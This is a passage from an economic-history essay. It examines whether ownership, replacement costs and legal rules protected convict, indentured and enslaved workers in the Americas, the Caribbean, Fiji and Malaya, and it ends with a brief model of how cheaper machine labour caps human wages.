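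*The New South and the New Slavery*, in the New Georgia Encyclopedia, attributes Georgia's abolition of convict leasing in 1908 to growing pressure for reform, while Brinkley gives more weight to prices and political change. Both may be right, since politicians could more easily listen to reformers once companies had stopped fighting for cheap convicts.

Alabama, the last state to stop leasing convicts, is harder to explain by price alone. The state made a net profit of $3.3 million from leasing in the four years to 1926. TCI had given up convict labour in 1912, but the Sloss company kept county prisoners in its mines until 1928, so at least one large employer still found them worth having. By then the state depended less on the money and could afford to lose it. Leasing profits fell from 9 per cent of state revenue in the four years to 1918 to 3 per cent in the four years to 1926, mainly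 because other revenue had grown. In 1924 guards tortured a prisoner to death by lowering him into boiling water, and the investigation that followed added to the pressure to end leasing.

High lease prices did little for the prisoners still in the camps. High prices gave employers a reason to hire other workers, and when companies stopped leasing prisoners, the states put them on chain gangs and public farms. Brinkley thinks the prisoners' lives hardly changed.

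### Chinese contract workers in Cuba

Between 1847 and 1874, ships landed about 125,000 Chinese workers in Cuba, almost all men. Most went to sugar estates, where they worked alongside enslaved Africans. Their contracts bound them for eight years, usually at four pesos a month with food and clothing. A planter paid the importer for the contract at the start and could sell it to another employer. He therefore had more at stake, at least in the early years, than an Alabama mining company that paid by the month.

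Planters had a way to keep men after their contracts ended. From 1860, Cuban regulations required men who finished a contract to sign another or leave the island, and many could not afford the passage. An employer who could compel a man to stay had some reason to keep him fit, but did not have to treat him better to make him stay.

In 1874 the Chinese government sent a commission led by the official Chen Lanbin to investigate. It took 1,176 statements and received 85 petitions. Most of the men said that recruiters had kidnapped or deceived them. They described beatings, hunger and suicides, and employers who refused to release them when their contracts ended. The commissioners were looking for abuses, which may have influenced what they recorded, but they could hear only from survivors.

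It is much harder to say how fast the men died. An 1877 census counted fewer than 50,000 Chinese people on the island. So few women had arrived that hardly any births offset the deaths, but some men had left and the census missed others. The fall in numbers is consistent with very heavy mortality, but it doesn't provide a yearly death rate to compare with those of enslaved people on the same estates.

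Cuba's planters lost this supply for political reasons. Portugal closed Macao, the main port of departure, to the traffic in 1874, and a treaty between China and Spain ended contract emigration to Cuba in 1877. The workers had a government that could act for them, but it took nearly thirty years to do so.

### Did ownership protect anyone?

Ownership was not enough to keep people alive. The newly bought Africans on the Codrington plantations in Barbados died faster than any group of prisoners in the table above.

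In the American South, enslaved people cost much more than the prisoners whom railroads and mines leased a generation later, and they died far less often. Ownership probably explains part of the difference in deaths. Unlike a lessee, an owner could expect to profit from a healthy twenty-year-old for decades, and from a woman's children. But prisoners also lived in crowded stockades, away from relatives who might have fed or nursed them, and often did more dangerous work. Without records of owned and leased people doing the same jobs in the same place, we cannot reliably say how much of the difference came from ownership.

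Owners also had a reason to object when someone harmed a person they had hired out, as John Mann found when he shot Lydia, whom he had hired. In Texas in 1879 and 1880, guards shot and killed 35 leased prisoners who were trying to escape. In nearly every case, a coroner's jury found that the guard had been doing his duty.

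## Could a rule make deaths costly to the employer?

In 1870 the British colony of Trinidad tried to make workers' deaths costly to planters by refusing them replacements. The workers came from India, usually on five-year indentures, and the colony had organised their migration since 1845. An official called the Agent-General of Immigrants set each estate's allotment of new arrivals, so planters could not buy as many workers as they wanted.

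Section 67 of the colony's Ordinance 13 of 1870 used this dependence to penalise estates with high death rates. If more than 7 per cent of the indentured workers on an estate died in a calendar year, the Agent-General could not send anyone new there for the whole of the next year. After that, he had to be satisfied that newcomers' health would be safe there before he sent any.

The limit was lenient. A planter could still receive new workers if seven in every hundred died each year. At that rate, about three in ten would die before their five years were up. State prisoners in Alabama's coal mines died at almost as high a rate in the mid-1890s.

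British Guiana, the other main West Indian destination for indentured workers, had a different test. In March 1870 Lord Granville, then colonial secretary in London, told its governor to stop allotting indentured workers to any estate whose death rate was double the colony's average for Indian workers aged 16 to 50. The rate had to be double both that year's average and the five-year average. If workers were dying equally fast on every estate, none would fail this test. Granville also let workers on a failing estate move to a healthier one. This right was valuable because indentured workers could not normally leave. In Trinidad, courts convicted them of vagrancy for being off their estates without a pass. In March 1871 Granville's successor, Lord Kimberley, told other colonies in *Circular addressed to the Officer Administering the Government* to adopt whichever of the two tests they found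 convenient.

### How the penalty changed the planter's sums

To illustrate Trinidad's rule with invented figures, suppose an estate has 60 indentured workers, each death costs the planter 10, and he expects to make 50 from the newcomers due next year. The first four deaths cost him 10 each. The fifth takes the estate's death rate over 7 per cent, so he also loses the 50 from the newcomers, and that death costs him 60. The sixth costs him 10 again.

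The rule therefore gave him a strong reason to prevent the fifth death, but no new reason to prevent the first or the sixth. A planter who had already passed the limit in June faced no further penalty that year, and the a penalty did not matter to a planter who did not want new workers. The rule also counted only indentured immigrants, so it gave no reason to prevent the deaths of babies born on the estate.

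Other parts of the law guaranteed workers a minimum of protection, at least on paper, however many deaths an estate had. The Agent-General or a deputy had to visit every estate at least once every six months, inspect the workers and the labour book, and report to the governor. Each estate needed a certified hospital with places for 10 per cent of its indentured workers. A government doctor had to visit twice a week and could send patients to a public hospital. The governor could cancel workers' indentures at any time, and the planter then lost those workers.

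In practice, the doctors had too much to do. *British Colonial Healthcare in a Post-Emancipation Plantation Society* (Jacklin 2009) finds that in the early 1870s five doctors covered about 118 estates. Each had to see around 2,200 indentured workers on around 24 estates twice a week, which meant about 48 estate visits. Governor James Longden had given out these posts as patronage, partly to preserve the doctors' existing relationships with planters, and the colony's Surgeon-General could not dismiss the doctors. In 1875–76 a new governor, Henry Irving, replaced them with full-time salaried doctors who had to live in their districts.

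### The first results

The Agent-General, Henry Mitchell, enforced the penalty. Jacklin reports that Mitchell refused new workers to 20 estates in 1870, about 17 per cent of the colony's sugar estates, and to 11 in 1871. Sir Clinton Murdoch, an emigration commissioner in London, counted the penalised estates by the year of the deaths and got 20 for 1869 and 10 for 1870. He thought the rule was "producing its effect".

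His figures for deaths in 1870 also look encouraging.

| People on Trinidad estates, 1870 | Number | Deaths | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentured, in their first two years | 3,953 | 239 | 6.0 |
| Indentured, after two years | About 4,280 | 120 | 2.8 |
| All indentured workers | 8,236 | 359 | 4.4 |
| Others, including free workers and children | 9,020 | 160 | 1.8 |

Mitchell's own figure for the death rate that year was 4.8 per cent, which he called unprecedented. Jacklin concludes from the immediate fall that a large proportion of the earlier deaths had been preventable. That is plausible, but a one-year change is weak evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

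One problem with such a rule is that a small estate could break the limit by chance. The ten estates over the limit in 1870 had only about 600 indentured workers between them, an average of 60 each. Five deaths were enough to put an estate of that size over the limit. Even if its workers had faced only the colony's average risk of death, it would have gone over in about one year in eight. Some of the 20 estates over the limit in 1869 had probably been unlucky, and would have done better in 1870 whatever their owners did.

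The penalty could also lower an estate's death rate without improving anyone's treatment, because newcomers had the highest death rates. The clearest figures come from British Malaya. *Mortality and Indian labour in Malaya, 1877-1933* (Shlomowitz and Brennan, 1992) gives yearly death rates for 1884–89 of 57.5 per thousand in the first year of a contract, 27.9 in the second and 13.5 in the third. At those rates, an estate with equal numbers of workers in each contract year would lose 33 per thousand. If nobody new arrived the following year, the rate would fall to about 21. An estate that Trinidad barred from taking new workers would have benefited in the same way.

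The ordinance dates from 1870, so the deaths of 1869 happened before it could influence planters. The colony made other changes at about the same time, including compulsory medical visits, minimum standards for barracks and new rules about food. A longer series might have separated their effects, but according to Jacklin, few statistics from the 1870s survive.

### Feeding the new arrivals

The rules about food provide a better test, because Mitchell followed people who arrived in different years. Among those who came before 1869, nearly 7 per cent died in each of the first two years, compared with under 3 per cent a year after that. In 1869 an ordinance began requiring employers to supply rations for a year after arrival. In July 1871 Kimberley, in *Circular to Coolie Colonies*, sent other governments Murdoch's report on what followed. ("Coolie" was a common and demeaning term for Asian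 labourers.)

Among the 1869 arrivals, the death rate in the first year fell to about 4 per cent. In the second year the compulsory rations stopped, and 10.7 per cent of them died. Over both years, they died at a slightly higher rate than the people who had come before rationing began. The colony responded in 1870 with another ordinance, which extended rations to two years.

Murdoch believed that people died in their second year because they had gone back to feeding themselves. New workers earned little, so hunger is a likely cause. But rationing may also have kept frail people alive through their first year who then died in the second. Mitchell said that the workers who failed to earn the value of their first-year rations were mainly the delicate and weakly, who would have died without them. On either explanation, a year of food delayed deaths more than it prevented them.

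People who arrived in 1870 died at less than half the average rate for new arrivals in the previous four years. This is good evidence that food helped in the first year, since two successive groups did better with it. It cannot show whether the second year of rations solved the problem. Murdoch also noticed apparent errors in Mitchell's figures that he could not explain, but he thought they did not affect the conclusions.

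Under the law, planters supplied food and workers paid for it out of their wages. Employers disliked the system because they lost money on anyone too weak to earn the cost of the rations, and many workers disliked it too. Murdoch answered the employers with a version of the replacement-floor argument. He wrote that keeping alive labourers "whom it has cost them so much to introduce" mattered far more to employers commercially than a small loss on some of those labourers' work.

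He was probably right about the arithmetic. Reports from the estates showed that rationed workers often worked better than unrationed ones. Yet planters had not provided the food until the law made them. Mitchell and Arthur Gordon, who governed Trinidad from 1866 to 1870, had also tried to persuade planters to reduce deaths voluntarily, with little success.

### Why Mauritius had no such rule

Gordon had proposed the 7 per cent rule himself. When Kimberley's circular reached him in June 1871, he was governor of Mauritius, a sugar island in the Indian Ocean with a large Indian workforce. He replied that the change was badly needed, and that he now preferred British Guiana's test because it was less likely to be unfair in exceptional cases. He then explained why he would not put the proposal to the island's legislature.

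| | Trinidad | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed new workers | The government allotted them | Planters engaged them in India for their own estates |
| Effect of many deaths | No new workers for a year if over 7 per cent died | None |
| Removing workers from a bad estate | The governor could cancel indentures at any time | Neither the governor nor the Protector could remove them |
| Inspection | At least every six months | No fixed times |
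| Estate doctor | A government officer | The planter's own appointee |
| Hospital places | For 10 per cent of indentured workers | For 3 per cent, and no hospital required below 30 men |

Mauritius had a Protector of Immigrants, an official much like the protectors Britain had appointed for enslaved people in some colonies. However many people had died on an estate, he had to send India the planter's request for workers if the planter gave a satisfactory guarantee that he would repay his share of the cost. Gordon knew of planters who had been convicted in court for their treatment of workers and still received new ones as before. The Protector, the magistrates and the medical inspectors also reported different numbers of deaths for the same districts, so planters could have disputed any limit based on those figures.

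The obstacle was the island's Council of Government, where members from outside the administration outnumbered officials by nearly two to one. All of these outside members were planters or closely connected with planting. The Colonial Secretary of Mauritius, Gordon's senior official, told him it would be hopeless to expect their support. Gordon decided to keep the despatch from the council for the time being.

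Gordon had faced the same kind of opposition in Trinidad, but his position there was stronger because London ruled Trinidad directly as a Crown Colony and he had powerful friends in Britain. Louis de Verteuil, a doctor and member of Trinidad's legislature, wrote that when Gordon could not tame his opponents he "did not hesitate to crush them". The Trinidad rule also relied on Mitchell, whom Gordon remembered for "turning the scale in favour of the immigrant" whenever he could. Indian workers in both colonies had no vote on the rule, and whether they got it depended on how much power the planters had over the governor.

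### Who paid for the passage?

Planters paid only part of the cost of bringing workers from India. In Mauritius they repaid a share of it. In Trinidad, Murdoch's report implies that the colony also paid part, since he noted that it would have no expense for bringing in workers who moved there from another colony. As in the earlier model, this subsidy lowered the planter's replacement cost and weakened his reason to keep a worker alive.

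Many workers had the right to a free passage home after completing their service, which added to this problem. A worker who died never claimed the passage, so the death spared the colony or the planters that expense. In 1870, 120 people in Trinidad gave up the right for ten acres of land each.

A subsidy increases the penalty. The less a planter paid for each new worker, the more he stood to gain from an allotment, and the more he lost when the Agent-General refused him one. Trinidad's rule could therefore hurt a planter even where public money had made it cheap for him to replace a worker who died. This is an advantage over relying on price, provided that officials are willing to refuse allotments.

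### Fiji

Fiji began taking indentured Indians in 1879. Its government counted deaths, inspected estates and reported on both to the colony's legislature, as in the Fiji Legislative Council's *Annual Report on Indian Immigration* for 1891. But people went on dying at high rates. Fowler's *A Want of Care* uses these reports to trace the yearly death rate among indentured Indians and their children, which fell from 5.6 per cent in 1886 to 2.1 per cent in 1887, then rose to 5.3 per cent in 1895. That year, the death rate among Indians in Fiji who were no longer under indenture was 2.2 per cent.

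Following the historian Kenneth Gillion, Fowler blames the fall in sugar prices in the mid-1880s and again in the early 1890s. Several companies failed, and even the largest, the Colonial Sugar Refining Company, warned that it might collapse. Managers cut costs and set larger daily tasks. The government depended on the sugar companies for its revenue, so it was reluctant to interfere, and it employed too few inspectors to supervise the estates properly.

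In the earlier model, a lower crop price makes overwork less profitable. But a company close to failure may need to save money immediately, even if it loses workers later as a result. Low prices also weakened the guaranteed floor in Fiji, because the government feared that enforcing the rules would ruin the colony.

Prices cannot explain all of the fall in the death rate, which had halved by 1897, several years before the prosperity that Gillion credits for the main improvements in living conditions. The rates also include children, and in 1897 almost half of those who died were babies under a year old. In 1895 a third of infants died.

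Officials repeatedly blamed the mothers for a "want of care". Many of these women worked in the cane fields all day and had to leave their babies on sacks at the edge of the field or in a nursery full of flies. Unlike a slave owner, an employer of indentured women had no claim on their children, so he had even less financial reason to give a mother time to nurse.

Most adults who died had been in Fiji for only a short time. Duncan, in *Death on Fiji plantations, 1900-1909*, found 1,180 deaths of indentured workers over the age of twelve in the colony's death register for those ten years. More than three-quarters of those with a recorded age were in their twenties, and 55 per cent of all the deaths came in the first two years of a contract. For 20 people, the only recorded cause was weakness, exhaustion or debility.

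About 1.5 per cent of adult workers died each year in this period, far below Trinidad's limit. But death rates varied widely between districts. The second most dangerous district was Macuata, which had its own resident inspector. Duncan points out that the inspector was a single official on an isolated island, and that workers on Macuata's new plantations had to do more of the heavy work of preparing soil.

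Some rules addressed the causes of death more directly than a limit on numbers could. The main causes of death in the 1890s were dysentery, diarrhoea and anaemia. Much of the anaemia was caused by hookworm, a parasite that enters through bare feet on ground fouled by human waste. In 1908 Fiji required better drainage, clean water, separate kitchens and, in new barracks only, larger rooms. An inspector could check a drain before anyone died. But the law passed almost thirty years after the colony began importing workers.

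### Malaya

The record in Malaya was worse. Employers there used indentured Indians mainly on sugar estates, and the colonial government regulated the system from 1877. Shlomowitz and Brennan find no long-run fall in the death rate, and the worst years came in the system's last decade.

They suggest three explanations without weighing them against each other. Malaria was extremely common in Malaya, and most recruits came from parts of southern India where few people had acquired resistance to it. Many recruits were already in poor health. Recruits also did hard work in crowded, dirty conditions, and in the 1870s and 1880s some estates did not feed new arrivals whose work fell short.

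Two changes around 1900 made things worse. The authorities shortened contracts from three years to two, and later to 600 working days. This freed people sooner, but it also meant that a larger share of the workforce had just arrived and that an employer lost less future work when someone died. Recruiters lowered their physical standards during a famine in India in 1900, and again in 1904–05 because employers wanted more workers. When labour was scarce, employers accepted weaker people, who were more likely to die.

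The official figures understate the deaths. Employers sent chronically sick workers back to India, and nobody recorded what happened to them. If a sick worker ran away and died, officials did not count the death against the estate. Similar gaps would weaken any penalty based on deaths, because an employer could avoid it just as well by sending a dying person away as by curing them. In Fiji in the early 1890s, more than a quarter of the immigrants either died or went home as unfit during their five-year term.

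The British government ended Indian indenture in Malaya by decree. The last indentured workers arrived in 1910, and over the next two years the death rate among those still under contract fell sharply. No newcomers were arriving to face their first year of malaria. The death rate among free Indian workers, who kept arriving in large numbers, fell more slowly, from over 20 per thousand in the 1910s to below 10 in the 1930s.

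### How India stopped the supply

Planters did not control the larger supply of workers from which each estate received its allotment. India's government could stop emigration to a colony, as it did for the West Indies from 1848 to 1850, partly because so many people had died. Jacklin argues that Trinidad's planters made reducing deaths among indentured workers a priority because of the risk of another stoppage. India also put pressure on the shipping. In the 1856–57 season, more than 17 per cent of the Indians who sailed for the West Indies died on the way. Officials in the Caribbean and London largely blamed the passengers' health. After Britain took direct control of India in 1858, the new administration investigated and found that nobody was enforcing the basic health rules on the ships. Deaths at sea fell slowly and unevenly, to an average of about 1.7 per cent on voyages to Trinidad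 in the 1880s.

Colonies still wanted workers when indenture ended. In the 1912 season, recruiters signed up 3,761 people for Trinidad, and officials in India rejected 1,121 of them as unfit or unsuitable. The pressure to end indenture came mostly from Indians. In 1912 the nationalist politician Gopal Krishna Gokhale moved to abolish it in India's Imperial Legislative Council, but the government's majority defeated the motion. Critics outside India had also been exposing conditions in Fiji, including the missionary J. W. Burton in a 1910 book. Campaigners objected to the deaths, the criminal penalties, the abuse of women and the insult to Indians as a people. By then, the death rate in Fiji was well below its 1890s peak.

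In March 1916 another nationalist, Madan Mohan Malaviya, proposed abolition again, and the viceroy, Lord Hardinge, accepted it in principle. But the government planned to let recruiting continue while the colonies arranged a different system. Mohandas Gandhi and others organised protests across India against the delay. In March 1917 the government used its wartime powers to halt the emigration of labourers, officially because it needed men for the war. Planters could no longer replace their indentured workers, but the workers' contracts remained in force. Fiji cancelled the last of its indentures on 1 January 1920.

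## Which protections held under slavery itself?

Enslaved people had legal protections from the seventeenth century onwards, but the men responsible for enforcing them usually owned slaves or depended on slaveholders. The protections enslaved people managed to use were often more modest, such as a vegetable plot or a price for their freedom recorded by a notary.

### Slave codes

Louis XIV issued the Code Noir, a slave code for the French Caribbean, in 1685. It required owners to give each enslaved adult at least a measure of cassava and either two pounds of salt beef or three of fish every week, and two suits of clothes every year. Owners could chain and whip enslaved people but not torture or mutilate them. Anyone whose owner did not feed them could complain to the king's attorney, who had to prosecute at no cost to the complainant.

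But the code also barred courts from treating an enslaved person's statement as proof. In 1788 fourteen people from a coffee plantation in Saint-Domingue went to the court at Cap-Français and accused their owner, Nicolas Le Jeune, of torturing women he suspected of poisoning. Investigators found two women in chains with burned legs. Planters petitioned on Le Jeune's behalf, and the judges acquitted him, although the colony's administrators had hoped to make an example of him.

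Charles IV of Spain issued a slave code for all his colonies in May 1789. It limited a whipping to 25 lashes, gave enslaved people two hours a day to work for themselves, and told priests to secretly report abuses. Slave owners in Havana, Caracas and New Orleans protested that the code would ruin them and encourage revolt, and the Crown suspended it in 1794. Older Spanish customs survived, including letting enslaved people buy their freedom.

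In most British colonies, assemblies elected by slave owners wrote the amelioration laws, which aimed to improve the treatment of enslaved people without freeing them. Jamaica made the magistrates and vestrymen of each parish a council of protection, but these men were mostly planters, and enslaved people could not testify against white people. The Leeward Islands passed an amelioration act in 1798. In 1810 Edward Huggins, a planter on Nevis, had about thirty people whipped in the public market at Charlestown, including one man who received 365 lashes. Magistrates were present, so the prosecution did not need enslaved witnesses, but a jury of colonists still acquitted him.

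Virginia's courts openly put property rights before humanity to slaves. In 1825 a judge held that slaves were entitled to the court's humanity "when it can be exercised without invading the rights of property". Higginbotham and Kopytoff show in *Property First, Humanity Second* that a court dividing an estate might keep an infant with its mother and even out the shares with money, but it did not routinely keep husbands with wives, or older children with their parents. Enslaved people in Virginia could not own property or make a contract, and they could sue only for their freedom.

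### Officials who heard complaints

When Britain took Berbice from the Dutch, it kept a Dutch legal officer called the fiscal, who heard enslaved people's complaints against their owners and wrote down their testimony almost word for word. According to The Junto's *Q&A with Randy M. Browne* (2018), Berbice has the largest archive of first-person testimony from and about enslaved people in the Americas.

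The British government then created a separate official, the protector of slaves, in Trinidad in 1824 and in Berbice and Demerara-Essequibo in 1826. The new laws also banned most Sunday labour and the whipping of women. Under an 1830 order, printed in Hansard's *Condition of the slaves in the west*, six Crown colonies each had a protector who held office at the king's pleasure, so planters could not dismiss him. The rules also barred him from owning slaves.

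The protectors sided with owners most of the time. In a sample of 142 complaints about illness, childbirth and overwork from Trinidad and the colonies that became British Guiana, they dismissed 107. In 21 cases they fined the owner or manager, usually about £10, or sent the matter to a higher authority. The other 14 have no recorded outcome. About one in six of the decided complaints succeeded. Complaints about whipping may have done better, because the law set definite limits on punishment but barely covered medical care.

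Complaining was also dangerous and slow. Of 115 such complaints from British Guiana after January 1831, only three came from someone other than the victim, so sick people generally had to make the journey themselves. In December 1833 a man named Hope travelled more than seventy miles from the Skeldon plantation to tell Berbice's protector, John McLeod, that his manager had locked him in a dark cell for not finishing his work while ill. McLeod replied that anyone who could walk that far could do his work. In 1832 McLeod had turned away Allee, the mother of a six-month-old baby, because she had no pass from her estate, and he did not pursue her case even though she had brought a witness.

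Akinkunmi (2022), in *They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood*, examines eleven complaints from Berbice and Demerara between 1819 and 1830, including one that succeeded. In October 1829 Jacoba, Julia, Dorothea, Una and Effa told Demerara's protector that their manager, Mr Rush, had made them carry crushed cane from the mill from three in the morning until nine at night. When they refused a third day of it and cut cane instead, he put them in the stocks and then in solitary confinement, and repeated this for days. Nelson, the enslaved man who supervised the mill, confirmed how hard the work was. The protector fined Rush 1,000 guilders, but only for inflicting two punishments on the same day, so Rush remained free to set the same work again.

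The ban on whipping women led managers to use stocks and dark cells more. Lydia, who had given birth two months earlier, told the protector that she had spent every night for three weeks alone in a cell because she could not weed two rows of cane a day. Her baby was elsewhere, and the milk soured in her breasts. Managers could also bring complaints to the protector. In 1828 one brought three women before Berbice's protector for refusing to pick coffee off the ground and swearing at him, and the protector sentenced them to solitary confinement.

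Even so, enslaved people kept bringing complaints, and some knew the law well. Demerara's governor reported in 1824 that many followed debates in Parliament, and that those who could read passed on the news. Even when a complaint failed, the manager might have to answer questions, and protectors sometimes reprimanded an owner while dismissing the case. Much depended on the protector. Charles Elliot, who held the post in Demerara from 1830 to 1833, imposed fines more readily than his predecessor, and in one case fined an owner £40.

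Lean (2002), in *The secret lives of slaves*, uses the Berbice testimony to argue that enslaved people negotiated many customary limits on their work, and that owners seldom inflicted the worst punishments on most of them. The first point is convincing, since complainants often appealed to what was usual on their estate. Complaints are weaker evidence for the second, because people whom an owner had frightened into silence left no testimony.

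### Buying freedom by instalments

In Spanish colonies an enslaved person could agree a price for freedom and pay it off gradually, which was called *coartación*. Once the owner had fixed the price and accepted a first payment, the price also bound later buyers. María del Carmen, a 25-year-old African woman in Cuba, had already had four owners when she was sold again near Havana in 1813. *An Institution for the Advancement of Slaves into Freedmen* (Varella and Barcia) quotes the document in which her previous owner fixed her price at 350 pesos and declared himself bound by it.

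The fixed price mattered because owners could otherwise charge whatever a person would give to be free. In Havana between 1601 and 1610, people who bought their freedom paid 65 per cent more than the market price, according to the 82 surviving records. A town official called the *síndico* could represent an enslaved person in a dispute over the price, and Cuban regulations of 1842 obliged owners to accept a first payment of 50 pesos. But *síndicos* came from the same local elite as the owners. *Wage-Earning Slaves* (Varella and Barcia) finds that obstacles often stopped people from completing the purchase. Saving money was also much easier in a town, where people could hire themselves out, than on a sugar estate.

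Some owners let enslaved people buy their freedom because it was profitable, even though no law required it. Moes (1960), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, explains that a person with a chance of freedom would work harder than the whip could make them, and would usually pay more for their own freedom than any other buyer would pay for them. In an invented example, a man does his ordinary work and also pays his owner 50 a year from what he earns in his own time. After eight years he has paid 400. If another enslaved worker costs 300, the owner can replace him and keep 100, ignoring interest.

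John McDonogh, a Louisiana planter, gave the people he enslaved Saturday afternoons to work for themselves, and let them use their earnings to buy more of the week until all of it was theirs. About eighty of them sailed to Liberia in 1842. McDonogh calculated that over some sixteen years the scheme had earned him enough to buy twice as many people as he had freed. The account is his own and may flatter him, but it shows how a scheme that freed some people could pay for the enslavement of others.

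Skilled workers in towns had the best chance of buying their freedom. Emanuel Quivers, a foreman at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, earned $1.25 a day and bought himself, his wife and their four children within four years. In two districts of Cincinnati in 1835, 476 of 1,129 formerly enslaved people had bought their own freedom. These figures include only people who were already free, however, and Moes accepts that such purchases were very few compared with births into slavery.

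Moes thinks many Southern owners failed to see the profit. His examples probably overstate what an ordinary owner could have earned, since they come from owners who chose the arrangement and workers unusually able to pay. Southern restrictions on freeing slaves were also an obstacle. Legislatures often required freed people to leave the state, and in the 1850s Louisiana, Arkansas and Maryland banned owners from freeing anyone. Some enslaved people got round these laws by giving their savings to a free Black friend, who bought them and held them as slaves in name only. If the friend died, the friend's heirs could inherit them. Virginia did not recognise contracts with enslaved people, so an owner there could take a person's instalments and then refuse to free them.

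### Garden plots and markets

Most Jamaican planters did not supply all the food their workers needed. They gave each family a piece of rough or hilly land, often miles from the estate, and time to farm it. By the 1790s the law required a free day every fortnight outside the sugar harvest, in addition to Sundays. People grew yams and plantains on these provision grounds, kept pigs and chickens near their houses, and sold the surplus at Sunday markets. In 1774 the planter Edward Long estimated that enslaved people held about a fifth of the coin circulating on the island.

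The grounds saved planters a lot of money. In the earlier model, an owner who spends 6 a year on each worker's upkeep saves 3 of it if a garden supplies half. The worker makes up the difference by working on what would have been a day of rest, and goes hungry if the crop fails, as happened in the Jamaican hurricanes of the 1780s. The Code Noir had forbidden owners to offer a free day instead of rations, presumably for this reason, but French planters did it anyway.

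But the grounds also gave people food and money of their own. Bryan Edwards, a Jamaican planter and politician, wrote in 1793 that owners did not interfere with what people earned, and that people could leave their grounds to whomever they chose. Edwards was defending his own class, and none of this was a legal right, but the trade was real, since Jamaica's towns relied on enslaved growers for much of their food. A planter who seized the plots would have had to buy food to replace what they produced, and would have risked a confrontation with everyone on the estate.

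Enslaved people defended these customs when owners or legislatures broke them. In 1830 an agent for Lord Rolle, an absentee owner, ordered 77 people to move from Exuma in the Bahamas to another island at three days' notice, before they could harvest their crops. Forty-four of them, led by a man called Pompey, hid in the bush for about five weeks, then took a boat to Nassau to appeal to the governor. Magistrates had them flogged, including the women. The governor was furious about the floggings and sent the group back to Exuma.

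In Antigua, the assembly abolished Sunday markets in 1831 without providing another day for trading. Enslaved people came to market in protest, and others set fire to cane fields on several estates. The British government and the missionaries had wanted Sunday kept for worship, but the enslaved people who grew produce to sell lost both an income and a day away from the estate.

### The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32

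The largest revolt in the British Caribbean began as a plan for a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Montego Bay, followed the debate about slavery in the newspapers. He and others came to believe that Britain had granted freedom and the planters were withholding it. They planned to stop work after the Christmas holiday of 1831 and return only for wages. Some groups also prepared to fight. Christmas Day fell on a Sunday that year, and some planters refused to give the customary extra day off, which added a grievance to the demand for freedom.

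On 27 December people set fire to the Kensington estate, and the revolt spread across western Jamaica. At least 20,000 people took part, and some estimates reach 60,000. They burned estate buildings and cane but killed only about 14 white people. Troops and militia killed around 200 people, and courts then had more than 300 executed, including Sharpe. The market value of the people on trial did little to protect them, because Jamaica, like Virginia, compensated owners for those it hanged.

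An earlier revolt, in Demerara in 1823, also began with the belief that planters were hiding new rights. London had sent instructions to end the whipping of women, and the governor had delayed announcing them. Thousands of enslaved people locked up their managers and overseers and asked the governor for freedom or more days to themselves. *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* interprets the revolt as collective bargaining, which fits the demands and the small number of white deaths. The colony's forces killed roughly 200 people or more.

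In the short term both revolts left people worse off, and Jamaican colonists took revenge by destroying Baptist and Methodist chapels. In the longer term the Jamaican revolt probably hastened emancipation, as keeping slavery became much harder to defend as the safer course. Parliament took evidence on slavery in 1832 and passed the act abolishing it in August 1833. The revolt was one cause among several, since electoral reform had by then removed many of the planters' allies from the House of Commons and the public campaign was huge.

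### Was arbitrary government better for enslaved people?

In Book IV, chapter 7 of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith argued that slaves were better protected where officials answered only to a king than where slave owners held political power. He reasoned that a magistrate who protects a slave interferes with the master's property. Where the master sits in the colony's assembly or votes for it, the magistrate "dare not do this but with the greatest caution and circumspection". Smith believed this was why French planters managed their slaves better than English ones did. He also recalled that when a Roman called Vedius Pollio ordered a slave thrown to his fish for a slight fault, the emperor Augustus was horrified and made Pollio free all his slaves.

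The history of the British protectors supports Smith's reasoning. London could impose protectors on Trinidad and Berbice because neither had an elected assembly, while the assemblies of Jamaica and Barbados adopted weaker measures of their own. Planters on the Mauritius council likewise blocked protection for indentured workers forty years later. Smith would also have predicted the fine on Rush and the acquittal of Huggins.

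The French and Spanish cases support him less. Royal government did not convict Le Jeune, and the Spanish king withdrew his own code when slave owners objected. An absolute ruler who needed colonial revenue had reason to listen to planters even if they had no votes. A cruel man could also hold arbitrary power. Thomas Picton, Trinidad's first British governor, issued rules in 1800 that limited whippings to 39 lashes and gave nursing mothers shorter hours. But he owned slaves and ruled by terror, and he later stood trial in London for having a girl tortured.

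Smith's claim is least accurate as a prediction of who survived. Barbados had an assembly of slave owners, yet its enslaved population grew while Trinidad's shrank, partly because Trinidad had more recent arrivals from Africa. Murray (2001), in *The man that says slaves be quite happy in slavery*, argues that the nature of the work shaped enslaved people's lives more than anything else. A protector might punish an illegal flogging but could not change which crop they grew. The Bahamas kept an elected assembly and grew no sugar for export, and births there exceeded deaths.

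### What made a protection usable

An enforcer from outside the owners' circle made the clearest difference to whether written law protected enslaved people, but he also had to be able to act on what they told him. Jacoba and the others needed both, because only they and Nelson could describe what happened at the mill. Even then, the protector enforced only a precise rule and let the manager set the hours of work.

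Gardens and savings were different because people already had the food or the coins, so an owner had to take something away to end the arrangement. An owner who did so risked people running away or setting fires. These protections were unequal, since a skilled man in a town could save to buy his freedom and a woman in the cane fields rarely could. One protection could also fail while another held, as people found after 1834, when Britain replaced slavery with a period of compulsory "apprenticeship" under special magistrates. One magistrate, Hulme, fined an overseer £5 for locking up three people twice for the same offence. The overseer recovered the money by stopping the workers' allowance of herring, and when they complained, Hulme told them the law did not entitle them to it.

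## What changes when the replacement is a machine?

An employer who can get an hour of work from a machine for 20 dollars has no reason to pay a person 25 for it, so replacement cost limits a free worker's pay. Under slavery, replacement cost also set a minimum on the care an owner had reason to provide, because the owner lost that sum if the enslaved person died. It sets no such minimum for free workers, because nobody owns them.

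In both cases the worker is better off when a replacement is expensive. But a costly machine does not guarantee a good wage, because other people may be willing to do the job for much less than the machine costs.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a machine can do the equivalent of an hour of human work for 40 dollars at first, and that this cost halves each year. Suppose also that a person needs 80 dollars a day for food, rent and other essentials.

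| Years from now | Machine cost of an hour's work, and so the highest wage | Hours of work needed to earn $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | 2 |
| 1 | $20 | 4 |
| 2 | $10 | 8 |
| 3 | $5 | 16 |

The machine does not affect someone earning 15 dollars an hour until the second year, when the wage ceiling falls below that amount. After four years, nobody could earn 80 dollars a day. If machines also made food and housing cheaper, people could buy more with the same wage, so the outcome depends on whether machine work gets cheaper faster than the things people need.

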